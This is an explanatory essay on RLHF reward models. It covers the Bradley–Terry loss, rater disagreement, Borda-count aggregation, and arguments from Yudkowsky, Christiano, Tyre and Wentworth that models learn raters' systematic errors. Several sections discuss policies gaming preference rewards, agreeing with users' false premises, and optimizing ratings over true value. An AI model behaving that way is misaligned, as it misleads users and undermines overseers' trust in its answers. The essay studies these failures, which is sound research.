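# Reward models as predictors of rater preference, and what the policies trained on them inherit

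## How a reward model is trained and what it is used for

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgments of its answers. People compare answers and choose the one they prefer. A second network, the reward model, learns to predict those choices by scoring each answer, and the language model then learns to write answers that score highly. Developers use RLHF for tasks such as summarising an article or explaining a difficult letter, where people can recognise a good result but cannot write a program to recognise one.

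The method began outside language, in reinforcement learning, where the environment ordinarily supplies the reward, as a video game supplies points. In *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) assumed no such reward and asked a human overseer to choose between short stretches of an agent's behaviour. Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) made the general case for the method in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*. They proposed separating learning what to achieve, which the reward model does, from learning how to achieve it. They assumed that for many tasks judging an outcome is easier than producing it, so people could train systems to do things they cannot do themselves.

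Researchers at OpenAI then applied the method to language models. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon et al., 2019) used it to continue and summarise text, and *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020) improved the summaries. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) extended it to requests of all kinds and introduced InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that follows instructions. The same three steps are still used, though these models are long out of date.

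### Collecting preference pairs

A rater is a person paid or asked to read a prompt and pick the best of two or more answers from a model. Developers ask for choices because scores proved unreliable. In early experiments, Ziegler and colleagues found that people struggled to give consistent fine-grained scores. Their raters picked the best of four answers. The InstructGPT raters ranked between four and nine answers at a time, and a ranking of nine gives 36 pairs. Either way, the useful result is a set of preference pairs, each made up of two answers to the same prompt and a label for the one the rater preferred.

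About forty contractors did this work for InstructGPT. OpenAI screened them for sensitivity to the preferences of different groups and for skill at spotting harmful text, but not for knowledge of any subject. In that sense they were crowd raters rather than expert raters. To save money, OpenAI had most comparisons labeled by only one contractor each. On the comparisons where Ouyang and colleagues measured agreement, two contractors made the same choice 72.6% of the time.

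### Fitting the reward model

A reward model is usually built from a language model. Developers replace the last layer, which outputs probabilities for the next word, with one that outputs a single number, so the network gives a score to a prompt and answer. Training adjusts the weights so that, of two answers to the same prompt, the one a rater chose tends to score higher. The loss function, called the Bradley–Terry loss, treats the difference between the two scores as the log odds that a rater would choose one answer over the other.

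Ouyang and colleagues tested how well reward models predict the choices of raters outside the training data. They split their raters into five groups and trained each model on four of them. The models predicted 72.4% of the choices of raters in the training groups and 69.6% of the choices of raters in the group left out. The drop is small, but all five groups came from the same pool of contractors, so the test doesn't measure how well the scores would match an expert's.

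Once trained, the reward model scores samples in place of human raters, which greatly reduces the number of human judgments needed. For summarization, Ziegler and colleagues collected about 60,000 human comparisons, then trained a policy on two million machine-written samples scored by the reward model.

### Using the scores

The simplest use, best-of-N, does not change the language model. For each prompt, the developer samples N answers, scores them all with the reward model and keeps the one with the highest score. At N = 1 the reward model has no influence. As N grows, the selected answers have more of whatever earns a high score, whether or not it makes them better. Stiennon and colleagues used best-of-N to compare their reward models with ROUGE, an older formula that counts the words a summary shares with a reference text. Human approval peaked at a smaller N, and at a much lower level,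 when they selected summaries by ROUGE than when they used the reward models.

Best-of-N generates N answers for each one it delivers. Reinforcement learning avoids this by training the language model, called the policy in this role, to write answers that the reward model scores highly. The policy writes an answer, the reward model scores the whole answer, and an algorithm (proximal policy optimization in these papers) makes high-scoring kinds of answer more probable and low-scoring kinds less so. Raters take no part in this stage, and the 31,000 prompts OpenAI used for it in InstructGPT had no human labels.

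Developers also subtract a KL penalty from the score to limit how far the policy's answer distribution moves from that of its starting model. The more probable an answer has become since training began, the larger the penalty. (KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another.) Stiennon and colleagues gave two reasons for the penalty: it keeps the policy from settling on a single way of answering, and it keeps the answers similar to those the reward model was trained on, where its scores are meaningful. Ziegler and colleagues also needed it to keep the text coherent and on topic, because their raters judged only style. Lambert points out in *Over Optimization*, a chapter of his online book on RLHF, that reinforcement learning typically moves a model much further from its starting point than best-of-N does.

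Raters preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters, trained this way, to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. But raters had also supplied the training signal, and Ziegler and colleagues had already called it "perilous" to evaluate a model with the people who trained it. Their approval shows that the model fits their judgments, but not whether those judgments capture what matters. Ouyang and colleagues partly addressed this by hiring new raters who had produced no training data, and these raters preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate. This result makes it unlikely that the model had merely fitted the quirks of the forty original raters, but it cannot rule out mistakes that most people make.

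### What a score could stand for

A training example for the reward model consists of a prompt, a chosen answer and a rejected answer. The training target is the rater's choice, so whether an answer is true, complete or useful affects the reward model's training only to the extent that it affected what raters chose. Stiennon and colleagues describe their reward model as predicting the log odds that a summary is the better one "as judged by our labelers". Leike and colleagues had hoped for a reward model that captures the user's intentions, but they listed as an open assumption that a system can learn those intentions accurately enough.

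A reward model can score a false answer above a true one. Suppose a user writes that old church windows are thicker at the bottom because glass is a very slow liquid, and asks how long a pane takes to sag. Answer A explains that glass does not flow noticeably at room temperature and that the uneven thickness comes from how glassmakers once made panes. Answer B agrees with the user and describes, fluently and confidently, how the glass creeps downwards over the centuries. Many raters have heard this story and few know that it is false. If seven in ten choose B, a reward model that fits these labels will give B the higher score.

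That score could represent what these raters chose, what they would choose with more time and knowledge, or how good the answer is. B's higher score is correct as a record of what they chose. It is probably wrong as a forecast of what they would choose after an hour with a physics textbook, and it is wrong as a measure of quality, at least if a good answer has to be true.

An informed rater's choice can also differ from the better response, though this is harder to see. A rater who knows the physics might still pick B because it is friendlier to the user. Many prompts also have no independent standard of quality. When Stiennon and colleagues compared summaries themselves, with time and a clear idea of what they wanted, they agreed with one another only 73% of the time. The church window question has a factual answer, but when the question is how to balance a short summary against a full one,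 it is not obvious what "quality" would mean beyond the judgment of careful readers.

The gap between actual and informed choices appeared in the first experiments with summaries. The policies of Ziegler and colleagues copied whole sentences from the source text, and raters preferred the results to summaries written by people. The researchers suggested one possible reason, that some raters checked for copying as a quick test of accuracy. Stiennon and colleagues later wrote that raters had considered these summaries good, while the researchers had considered them fairly poor. In response, they gave raters detailed instructions, a shared chat room and regular feedback, and reached 77% agreement between raters and researchers. Closer supervision can evidently bring raters' choices nearer to a considered judgment, provided that the supervisors can tell which answer is better.

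Instructions also determine what a rater's choice is about. Ouyang and colleagues told their raters to put helpfulness to the user first when labelling training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation. The same rater, knowing the same facts, could label the same pair of answers differently under the two rules. Raters were also generally expected to skip comparisons they lacked the expertise to judge. This rule is sensible, but it protects against answer B only if the rater notices that expertise is needed, and a fluent account of something the rater already believes gives them no reason to notice.

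### Reward models beside checkers, rubrics and judges

Apart from the KL penalty, InstructGPT's reward came entirely from a reward model trained on preference pairs. By 2026 developers could also use several other kinds of reward, and *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes two of them alongside RLHF. With verifiable rewards, a program checks the answer, for instance by comparing a math result with the known solution. With rubric rewards, a language model judges the answer against a list of written criteria, and its assessments are combined into one number. Rubric rewards extend training to questions without a single right answer, but the training then depends heavily on how good the judge is.

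*Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) shows how these fit together. It describes an eight-stage recipe that Amazon researchers tried on an open model of 106 billion parameters. After supervised fine-tuning on example answers, the model trains on reasoning and coding with verifiable rewards, then on following instructions with a rubric judge, then on three kinds of tool use. RLHF comes last, to improve open-ended answers for which no hard check exists. The researchers ordered the stages mainly by how easily a policy can game each reward, that is, collect it without doing what the developer wanted. They consider this risk real for the preference reward, so they give the policy little time to exploit it. The final stage still raised the model's win rate on the Arena-Hard v2 benchmark from 38.6% to 53.0% in creative writing and from 83.1% to 89.1% on hard prompts.

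This recipe may not be typical of the largest laboratories. As Chang and colleagues complain, published accounts of such training tend to leave out the details another team would need.

Raters' choices also shape language models through methods that don't use a classic reward model. *A Six-Dimensional Taxonomy of Post-Training Adaptation Techniques with Applications in AI Governance* (2026) calls RLHF the "canonical alignment technique" but also lists direct preference optimization, which trains the policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) surveys earlier work in which some rubrics are derived from preference pairs. If most raters chose B, a rubric derived from their choices could reward agreement with the user, just as a reward model would. An automatic checker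 would catch the error about window glass only if someone had already supplied the right answer, which rarely happens in ordinary conversation.

InstructGPT itself sometimes behaved like answer B. Asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, it accepted the premise and listed several theories. Ouyang and colleagues suspected that the training data held too few prompts with false premises for the model to have learned how to handle them. They suspected the labels for a different fault, long hedging answers to simple questions. Their instructions asked raters to reward humility about what one knows, and the reward model may have picked up a preference for hedging in general. These suspicions point to different places where training can go wrong, and Leike and colleagues had counted it as an advantage of a separate reward model that one can examine it and the policy separately. The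 first question is whether a reward model that scores B above A has learned the habits of its raters, something about the quality of answers that the labels failed to bring out, or a mixture. The second is how much of that the policy takes over when it trains on the scores, including in conversations unlike any that the raters judged.

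## What the Bradley–Terry loss makes a reward model estimate

With enough labels and a flexible enough network, the score differences that minimise the Bradley–Terry loss match the log odds of raters' actual choices. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) traces the statistical model behind the loss to a 1929 paper by Zermelo and its formalisation to Bradley and Terry in 1952. In sport, the model gives each player a strength and derives the chance of a win from the difference between two players' strengths. In reward modeling, answers replace players and raters' choices replace match results.

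### From the loss to the log odds

For two answers A and B to the same prompt, let d be the score difference r(A) − r(B). The logistic function turns d into a predicted probability that a rater chooses A:

σ(d) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d))

A reward difference of 0 between two responses gives a 50% predicted probability that the rater prefers the first. If the first response's reward is higher by 1, the probability is 73%, and if it is higher by 2, the probability is 88%. The loss for a single label is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the rater's choice, so confident wrong predictions produce the largest losses.

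Suppose that a share p of raters choose A. Averaged over raters, the loss on this pair is

L(d) = −p · log σ(d) − (1 − p) · log(1 − σ(d))

The slope of this function simplifies to σ(d) − p. While the predicted probability is below p, the slope is negative and raising d lowers the loss. Once the prediction is above p, raising d increases the loss. The minimum is therefore where σ(d) = p, and solving for d gives

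d = log(p / (1 − p))

which is the log odds that a rater chooses A.

In the church window example, seven in ten raters choose the false answer B. The loss is lowest, at 0.61, when B scores 0.85 above A. Equal scores give a loss of 0.69, and scoring A 0.85 above B gives 0.95.

Few real pairs have enough labels to measure a share like seven in ten. Most InstructGPT comparisons had a single label, so the observed share was either 0 or 1, and the log odds of 0 or 1 are infinite. Fang and colleagues describe the same problem in sport, where a player who wins every match gets an infinite estimated strength. Reward models mostly avoid it because one network scores every answer, so a label on one pair also shifts the scores of similar answers. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, point out that reward models rely heavily on this because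 they have so few comparisons per answer. A chatbot leaderboard they cite ranked 130 models from 1.7 million comparisons, while typical reward model data has half as many comparisons as answers. They prove that a network working from fixed features of the answers can still recover the underlying reward if the reward varies smoothly with those features and the Bradley–Terry assumptions hold. In practice, "seven in ten" therefore describes a group of pairs that the network represents similarly, such as confident myths paired with dry corrections.

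### What the labels leave undetermined

The loss depends only on the difference between two answers' scores. Adding 5 to both scores changes no prediction, so the labels cannot determine whether the answers score 1 and 2 or 6 and 7. In a sports league where a chain of matches connects every player to every other, the only freedom left is to add the same constant to every player's score. Raters usually compare answers to the same prompt, so no chain of comparisons connects one prompt to another, and each prompt has its own arbitrary constant. If an answer about window glass scores 4 and an answer about income tax scores 2, the gap comes from how the network happened to generalise, and the labels give no reason to think the first answer is better.

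Adding a constant to every score for a prompt makes no difference when a developer picks the best of N answers to that prompt, or in idealised reinforcement learning. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) gives the formula for the ideal policy, which multiplies each answer's starting probability by e^(β·r), where r is the answer's score and β is the optimization strength, and then rescales so that the probabilities for the prompt sum to one. The rescaling cancels the constant. The constant does matter to a developer who wants to reject answers below a minimum score. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) names the lack of a trustworthy threshold as a key weakness of Bradley–Terry scores.

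Comparisons between answers to different prompts would connect the separate scales. Sun and colleagues recommend them to reduce rater mistakes, which are less common when the gap in quality is large. Answers to different prompts tend to differ more in quality than two samples from one model on one prompt.

### One scale and consistent choices

A reward model gives each answer a single score, which limits the patterns of choice it can reproduce. If raters choose A over B 60% of the time and B over C 60% of the time, the odds are 1.5 to 1 for each pair. A model that matches both rates must predict odds of 2.25 to 1 for A over C, or 69%, whatever raters actually choose. Nine answers have 36 pairwise win rates but only eight independent score differences. When no set of scores fits all the win rates, minimizing the loss produces a compromise between them.

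A Bradley–Terry model cannot represent cyclic preferences. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) gives an example with three answers, where A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each two times in three. The log odds around this cycle add up to 3 log 2, about 2.1, but the model's log odds are score differences, which always add up to zero around a cycle. The best fit gives all three answers the same score and predicts 50% for every pair. This can happen even when every rater is consistent, since three raters who rank the answers ABC, BCA and CAB produce exactly these win rates.

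A more capable network doesn't necessarily remove the problem. Dong and colleagues show that a reward model's avoidable loss is exactly the sum of two parts. One comes from features too coarse to tell some answers apart, and it shrinks as the features become richer. The other comes from disagreements that no single score can reconcile, and it can grow because richer features expose more of them. In their experiments on joke ratings, sushi rankings and comparisons of chatbot answers, the total was often lowest at an intermediate number of features. They used two pretrained sentence encoders, so the best number of features for a large reward model is still unknown.

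The Bradley–Terry model also assumes that raters' errors follow a particular pattern. In Sun and colleagues' version, every answer has a fixed true value. Each rater adds a personal error to the value of each answer and picks the answer with the higher total. The difference between a rater's two errors follows the same logistic distribution, centered on zero, for every pair. Raters as a group therefore favor one answer over the other only when its true value is higher.

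### When only the order matters

Best-of-N uses only the order of the scores. Sun and colleagues argue that for such uses a reward model needs only what they call order consistency, meaning that the better of two answers always gets the higher score, and not accurate probabilities. Any strictly increasing transformation of the true reward has this property. Cubing every score, for example, would not change which answer is picked.

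They therefore propose a simpler method, in which an ordinary classifier takes one answer at a time and predicts whether a rater chose or rejected it. The classifier's log odds serve as the score. They compared this method with the Bradley–Terry loss in more than 12,000 training runs, using six base models and two datasets, and concluded that the classifier was a workable and more flexible alternative.

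Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty depends on the size of the score gaps between answers as well as their order. In the ideal policy, a score gap between two answers multiplies the odds of the higher-scoring one over the other by e^(β·gap), so two reward models that rank answers identically can produce different policies.

Order consistency with the truth also depends on raters being right more often than wrong. Sun and colleagues assume that a label matches the true order half the time when two answers are equally good, and more often as the gap widens. Most raters choose the worse answer to the church window question, which breaks this assumption.

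### Random and systematic error

Suppose A is better than B by 1 on the log odds scale and raters make only random errors. They choose A 73% of the time, so 27% of the labels are wrong, but a reward model that fits the full set of labels still puts A ahead by the correct amount, 1. If the developer collects three labels per pair and keeps the majority, the share of wrong labels falls to 18%, and it keeps falling with more raters.

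Now suppose that raters also give a bonus to answers that confidently agree with the user. This is a systematic rater error, and the log odds of choosing B become

(quality of B − quality of A) + (bonus for B − bonus for A)

With a quality gap of −1 and a bonus of 1.5 for B, the total is 0.5, and raters choose B 62% of the time, slightly less often than before. The standard error is about five percentage points with 100 labels and about half a point with 10,000. With more data, the fitted score difference settles at 0.5 in B's favour. Majority voting makes the labels worse, since the majority of three raters picks B 68% of the time.

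The labels on this pair are also not enough to detect the bias. Unbiased raters would choose B 62% of the time if B really were better by 0.5, and any other quality gap and rater bonus that add up to 0.5 would produce the same rate. Distinguishing these cases requires information from outside the choices, such as a gold label from a physicist.

### Pooled raters and the Borda count

Raters also differ from one another, and a reward model's training data usually doesn't identify who gave each label. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a choice but is missing from the reward model's input, such as the rater's identity or the instructions the rater followed. They prove that the Bradley–Terry loss combines choices across hidden contexts by a voting rule called the Borda count, which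 ranks each option by its average win rate against the others.

Halpern and colleagues give a short proof for a single prompt, assuming that each answer has its own score and that raters compare all pairs equally often. At the minimum, the derivative of the total loss with respect to each answer's score is zero. Each pair contributes the predicted win rate minus the actual one to this derivative, so the sum of an answer's predicted win rates must equal the sum of its actual win rates. An answer with a higher score has a higher sum of predicted win rates, so the scores must rank answers by the sum of their actual win rates.

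This ranking can contradict a direct comparison. Suppose that 60% of raters rank three answers X, Y, Z and 40% rank them Y, Z, X. X wins 60% of the time against both Y and Z, so its win rates add up to 1.2. Y wins 40% of the time against X and 100% against Z, so its win rates add up to 1.4. Z's add up to 0.4. Y therefore gets the highest fitted score, about 0.3 above X's, although most raters prefer X to Y. Z's score is about 1.2 below X's.

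| Comparison | Share of raters | Share predicted by the fitted scores |
|---|---|---|
| X over Y | 60% | 42% |
| X over Z | 60% | 78% |
| Y over Z | 100% | 82% |

One argument for putting Y first is that no rater ranks it last, while 40% of raters rank X last. Halpern and colleagues explain that the Borda count favours broadly acceptable answers over ones that a narrower majority prefers. The usual criticism is that it favours bland answers over distinctive ones that some people love and others dislike.

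The result also depends on decisions unrelated to what raters think. If raters see each pair containing Z less than half as often as X against Y, X comes first. Adding near-copies of Z to the comparisons helps Y again. Halpern and colleagues consider this a realistic worry because language models often produce many paraphrases of one answer. They also note that many developers replace the individual labels on each pair with the majority choice before training. The scores then rank answers by the number of majority contests they win (the Copeland rule), which puts X first.

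Raters could also influence the outcome by misreporting their preferences, a known weakness of the Borda count. If the 60% who favour X claimed to prefer Z to Y, Y's win rates would add up to only 0.8 and X would come first.

The proof assumes that each answer can have any score, regardless of the other answers' scores. Real reward models compute scores from features that answers share, which can make the Bradley–Terry fit rank one answer above another that every rater prefers. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes work by Ge and colleagues, who construct such cases for rewards that are linear in an answer's features.

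Siththaranjan and colleagues compare the Borda count with the average benefit to everyone. The two rank answers in the same order when hidden context adds the same kind of random variation to every answer. They can differ when a minority has much more at stake. In an example from the paper, a college admissions chatbot learns from mostly high-income students, who are mildly annoyed by information about a grant for low-income students. The reward model learns to score answers that mention the grant lower, even though the information matters a great deal to a few users. The researchers also prove that no deterministic method can always recover the order of average benefit from choices alone, even with unlimited data.

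### Strength of preference and disputed pairs

A choice records which answer a rater prefers but not by how much, so the size of a score gap depends on how often raters agree. If every rater prefers one answer for its slightly neater layout, the gap grows large. If raters split 60 to 40 over an answer with a dangerous error about medication, the gap stays small, however strongly the 60% feel.

*Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (2025) proves that no training method that uses only choices can always find the model people would most prefer, because choices do not show how much a gain on one prompt matters relative to a loss on another. *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training* (2025) argues that preference data alone is not enough for qualitative reasoning tasks. It also argues that even modest numerical feedback can greatly reduce the loss of information, although how to collect and calibrate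 such feedback remains an open question. However, in the experiments of *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?* (2014), direct comparisons of two items typically contained fewer errors than comparisons derived from separate ratings.

Since score gaps depend on rater agreement, the mix of easy and close comparisons in the data affects what a reward model learns. In *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Gooding and Mansoor (2023) trained four reward models for summarization, each on 2,000 comparisons. The model trained on a range of agreement levels predicted held-out choices best, and the one trained on the most disputed comparisons did clearly worse than the rest.

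In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained Bradley–Terry reward models and found similar gaps on pairs that raters disputed and pairs they agreed on, although in theory disputed pairs should have small gaps. They used two datasets with several labels per pair. Not counting near-ties, raters disagreed about which answer was better on 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. Most of the disagreements the researchers examined by hand involved matters such as length, format or an ambiguous request, and only a minority involved errors in the answers.

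This happened even when they trained on every individual label instead of the majority choice. They measured how well a small gap identifies a strongly disputed pair using AUROC, where 0.5 is chance. The models trained on every label scored 0.44 on MultiPref and 0.49 on HelpSteer2. Two much larger public reward models scored 0.49 and 0.40 on MultiPref. This does not follow from the derivation of the log odds, but the derivation assumes enough data to learn how raters split on each kind of pair. With about four labels per pair, a network may learn which features raters usually prefer but not which ones divide them.

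One response is to have the reward model predict a distribution of scores for each answer. Siththaranjan and colleagues tried this on a dataset from Anthropic in which some labels marked the more helpful answer and others the less harmful one. An ordinary reward model trained on both kinds of label scored the harmful answer higher on 25% of prompts designed to elicit one. When they used a distributional model and scored each answer by the low end of its distribution, this fell to 13%, while accuracy at judging helpfulness fell from 68% to 66%.

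Zhang and colleagues trained such models on ties and on whether each preference was slight or clear. Their version predicted choices as well as the Bradley–Terry models did. It identified disputed pairs with scores of 0.62 and 0.58 on the two datasets, which is better than chance but still weak. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* extends the idea to a probability for each level on a rating scale, with Bradley–Terry as a special case, and reports accuracy gains of 2.9% to 7.4% over earlier reward models. Its benchmarks test which answer a model scores higher, so these gains do not show that the predicted spread matches real disagreement. In the same work, labeling some answers as good, normal or bad to tie scores to an absolute scale improved the average benchmark results only slightly, if at all.

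These models can represent disagreement, but they cannot detect a mistake that raters share. If nearly every rater believed the myth about window glass, answer B would get a high score with a narrow spread.

*ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) tries to learn strength of preference directly. It orders comparisons by a rough signal of strength and trains the reward model to give larger gaps to those higher in the order. Of the three signals tested on MultiPref, response time did not help, perhaps because raters also had to fill in other fields. Raters' own statements of whether a preference was slight or clear improved accuracy on the RewardBench 2 benchmark by 0.6 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. Agreement among the four raters improved accuracy by 3 points and matched the ordinary method's final result with about 30% fewer pairs. However, collecting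 four labels for every pair is expensive, and agreement is an imperfect sign of strength. If all four raters believed the myth, this method would treat their choice of B as a strong preference and widen the gap.

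## The argument that the best predictor of ratings must model the rater's mistakes

With unlimited data, a reward model reproduces any mistake that most raters share. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher known for his warnings about advanced AI, drew a far stronger conclusion from this kind of reasoning in *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities* (2022), where he listed reasons to expect that powerful AI will kill everyone. Item 20 on his list concerns human feedback. Eli Tyre and John Wentworth (2023), in *On the lethality of biased human reward ratings*, quote the item in full and discuss why a somewhat inaccurate reward model should be so dangerous. Broken into steps, the argument runs:

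1. Human raters make systematic errors, regular enough for a short description to cover them.
2. A predictor that includes these errors fits the ratings better than one that describes only what people want, so its loss is lower.
3. Successful training finds the predictor with the lower loss.
4. This predictor also gives high scores to new kinds of answer that would cause raters to err.

Yudkowsky concludes that a system which perfectly learned and maximised the ratings would kill the raters. He calls this a fact about the environment, not the optimizer, because the ratings contain the same errors whichever algorithm learns from them.

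The church window question, where seven in ten raters choose the false answer B, supports the step about loss. A reward model that gives B a 70% chance of being preferred has an average loss of 0.61, compared with 0.95 for one that gives the true answer a 70% chance.

### Predicting the label or modelling the thing labelled

Paul Christiano, later the first author of the 2017 paper on learning from human choices, described a related problem in a 2015 essay, "Two Kinds of Generalization". He imagined two systems that label videos. One predicts the label a human would give. The other works out what a video shows, using a model of how descriptions correspond to videos that is roughly like the one in a person's head. Both would label an ordinary video of an apple correctly. But if a video showed only a written offer of $100 to anyone who classifies it as an apple, the system that predicts people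 might answer "apple", because a person might take the money. The other system would not, since the video contains no apple. A powerful search for videos that people would label "apple" would find bribes, threats and other tricks.

Christiano's contrast holds even if every label is correct. Both systems could then fit the data equally well, and a developer could not tell from the labels which one training had produced. Yudkowsky's argument adds a reason to expect the system that predicts people, because that system has the lower loss once the labels contain regular errors.

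Without such errors, the result depends on which solutions the training process favours. Christiano thought that a search for simple programs would tend to find the system that reasons about the human, and that a search for small circuits would tend to find the one that reasons about the apple. A short program can run an enormous computation, such as a detailed simulation of a person, but a circuit has to grow to compute more. A neural network of fixed size is like a circuit in this respect, though that doesn't settle what any particular network learns.

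### Where the premises can fail

Researchers have measured several regular habits among raters, such as a liking for long answers, but a short description may not cover most rater errors. The rule "raters reward confident agreement" applies to many answers. By contrast, a reward model that learns from the labels that raters believe glass flows learns little about whether they also believe people use only a tenth of their brains. It can generalize from one such error to others only if it has already learned, in pretraining, which myths people tend to believe.

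A dataset may also contain too few labels to reveal an error. If it has only three labels on the glass myth, there is about a one in five chance that most of them favour the true answer. On average, a model that follows the raters on this topic has a total loss about 1 lower than a model that ranks the true answer higher (three times the difference between 0.95 and 0.61). Standard precautions against overfitting, such as stopping training early, could easily outweigh a gain that small. With 300 labels, the gain is about 100, and the model is much more likely to learn the raters' error.

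Neural networks can tolerate many bad labels, but this does not count against the argument, because the tolerance does not extend to systematic rater error. Classifiers of handwritten digits still work when the training data have twenty noisy labels for every correct one, as long as the correct label is slightly more common than any particular wrong one. Systematic rater error removes this condition, as on the church window question, where the wrong label is the most common.

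A more serious objection is that a low loss doesn't require a model of the rater. Suppose a reward model estimates quality, adds 1.5 if an answer confidently agrees with the user, and adds a little for length. If raters have no other habits, this formula predicts their choices as well as a detailed simulation of a person would. It fits the earlier example in which a bonus of this size led 62% of raters to choose the worse answer. A simulated person might accept the $100 in Christiano's bribe example, but the formula has no term for money and would score the offer on its quality.

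The formula still repeats the raters' mistake in new cases, because it gives the same bonus to a confidently stated myth about tax law as to one about glass. Unlike a simulation of a person, it can't reveal new ways to fool people. Yudkowsky's conclusion requires a predictor closer to that simulation, or at least a collection of shortcuts broad enough to have the same effect.

Regular errors can also do very little damage. Suppose the quality of a model's answers follows a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and raters' bonuses for style vary independently of quality, with a standard deviation of 0.3. Picking the best of 100 answers by the raters' score then gives an average quality of 2.4, compared with 2.5 when picking by true quality.

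The outcome is different if one answer in a thousand has a flaw that lowers its quality to −5 but that raters mistake for a strength worth 10. A sample of ten answers will include one of these only about 1% of the time. A sample of 1,000 will include at least one 63% of the time, and its score of about 5 will usually beat the best of the others, at about 3.4. The reward model is accurate on almost every answer, but selecting from a larger sample makes it more likely that the chosen answer is one of the exceptions.

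### Whether a slightly wrong reward model matters

Tyre accepted that human ratings are biased, but asked why a reward model that is "a little off, in a predictable direction" should be catastrophic. It seemed to him that people would only lose some value where the model was wrong.

Wentworth thought the word "bias" was misleading because it suggests the data are roughly right. He argued that in many situations ratings are spectacularly far from what people want. He would accept an approximate reward model, but only if it was approximately correct everywhere. He connected this to Goodhart's law, which says that a measure tends to stop being a good measure once people optimize for it. He thought the danger came from how an approximation generalizes, and that imprecision alone was harmless. He allowed for larger errors about outcomes that score very low under both the approximation and the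 true values, which makes sense because an optimizer has little reason to seek those out.

Tyre replied with an example from his own life. At 20 he set out to maximise the number of pages he read each day, and he drifted towards light books that were quick to read. He thought he got little of what he cared about because the measure captured it imperfectly, not because he had applied the measure in some strange new domain. Wentworth could answer that page counts may have tracked value among the books Tyre chose before he started counting, but not among those he chose afterwards. That would be a failure of generalization, though an ordinary one. A reward model could likewise become unreliable without being given any exotic inputs.

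Tyre also doubted that "everywhere" was literally true, since some situations are too unlikely to matter. But he conceded most of the point, because a powerful AI would create options that nobody can foresee. Its idea of what is good would therefore have to hold up in situations that nobody considered when collecting the ratings.

A commenter on the dialogue objected to the word "everywhere". Suppose a score is the sum of true value and an independent error. If true value has the heavier tail, meaning that extreme values are more common than extreme errors, then selecting harder on the score keeps finding answers of higher and higher true value. The commenter, who had proved theorems on this with Drake Thomas, added that this can hold even when the error has the heavier tail, as long as both tails are light. Another commenter replied that the sum assumes the score contains some true value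 everywhere, whereas a misspecified score might match true value only on familiar cases and be unrelated to it elsewhere. The first commenter acknowledged that independence was an extremely strong assumption. In the examples above, the style bonus is independent of quality, but the rare flaw is not, because it raises the score while lowering quality.

Tyre considered whether enough data could close the gaps. He imagined giving a powerful AI a trillion examples of situations he would call happy, along with similar ones he would not, such as going camping and hating it. The AI would not learn his exact concept of happiness, but he had no exact concept for it to match. He hoped the examples would determine every aspect of happiness he cared about and leave only unimportant ones open. He would not mind if the AI preferred simulated people to biological ones, as long as they really enjoyed their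 lives, but he would be horrified if it produced figures that acted out having fun but felt nothing.

Wentworth expected an AI to form a roughly human concept of happiness, and thought it could do so without labels. He distinguished having this concept from aiming at it. When happiness and high ratings conflict during training, an AI that aims at high ratings gets more reward than one that aims at happiness. A similar distinction applies to a reward model's scores, although a reward model has no aims. A network may accurately represent whether an answer is true and still base its score on whether raters will believe it.

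He also pointed out that Yudkowsky's claim is conditional. It describes what happens if an AI optimizes hard for the ratings, but leaves open whether an AI trained on labelled examples would do so.

Tyre suggested that a system might learn simpler values first and keep them. Early in training, it has no detailed picture of how raters work, and "don't hurt people" is probably easier to learn than a theory of the rating process. But he noted that the system would have to generalize from particular harms to a broad rule, then stop before generalizing further to the process that produced the ratings. Wentworth replied that a system is general largely because it uses explicit models and planning instead of fixed habits. Tyre found the overall argument plausible but remained cautious, partly because GPT-4 seemed to him both general and closer to a collection of overlapping heuristics.

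The last exchanges were mostly about the policy's aims, but Tyre's point about order also applies to reward models. A reward model might learn that accurate, clear answers usually win long before learning anything about how raters think. If training then fixed the remaining mistakes with small corrections, the model would end up close to the formula with two bonuses.

Wentworth agreed that the problem would roughly disappear if raters knew everything. Even then, he said, training could not determine whether an AI wanted happy people or ratings that indicate happy people, if the two always went together in the data. Christiano described the same ambiguity.

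### Three senses of encoding a rater's psychology

A reward model encodes its raters' psychology in the weakest sense if it agrees with them where they are wrong. To test this, researchers need pairs on which the usual rater's choice conflicts with a gold label from an expert or a checkable answer. They can then see which answer the model scores higher. Agreement with the raters doesn't prove that the model learned the error from their labels, because the base model may already have learned the myth about glass from its pretraining text. Training a second reward model from the same base model on corrected labels would help to separate these explanations.

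A stronger claim is that the network represents the rater internally, for instance through a signal for "the reader will believe this" that is distinct from "this is true". Scores on familiar answers can't establish this, since the formula with two bonuses could produce the same scores. Researchers would have to find the signal inside the network, change it while holding other signals fixed, and check whether the score changes. Finding the signal would not be enough, because language models learn from text by and about people and so probably represent what readers believe in some form, whether or not the score depends on it.

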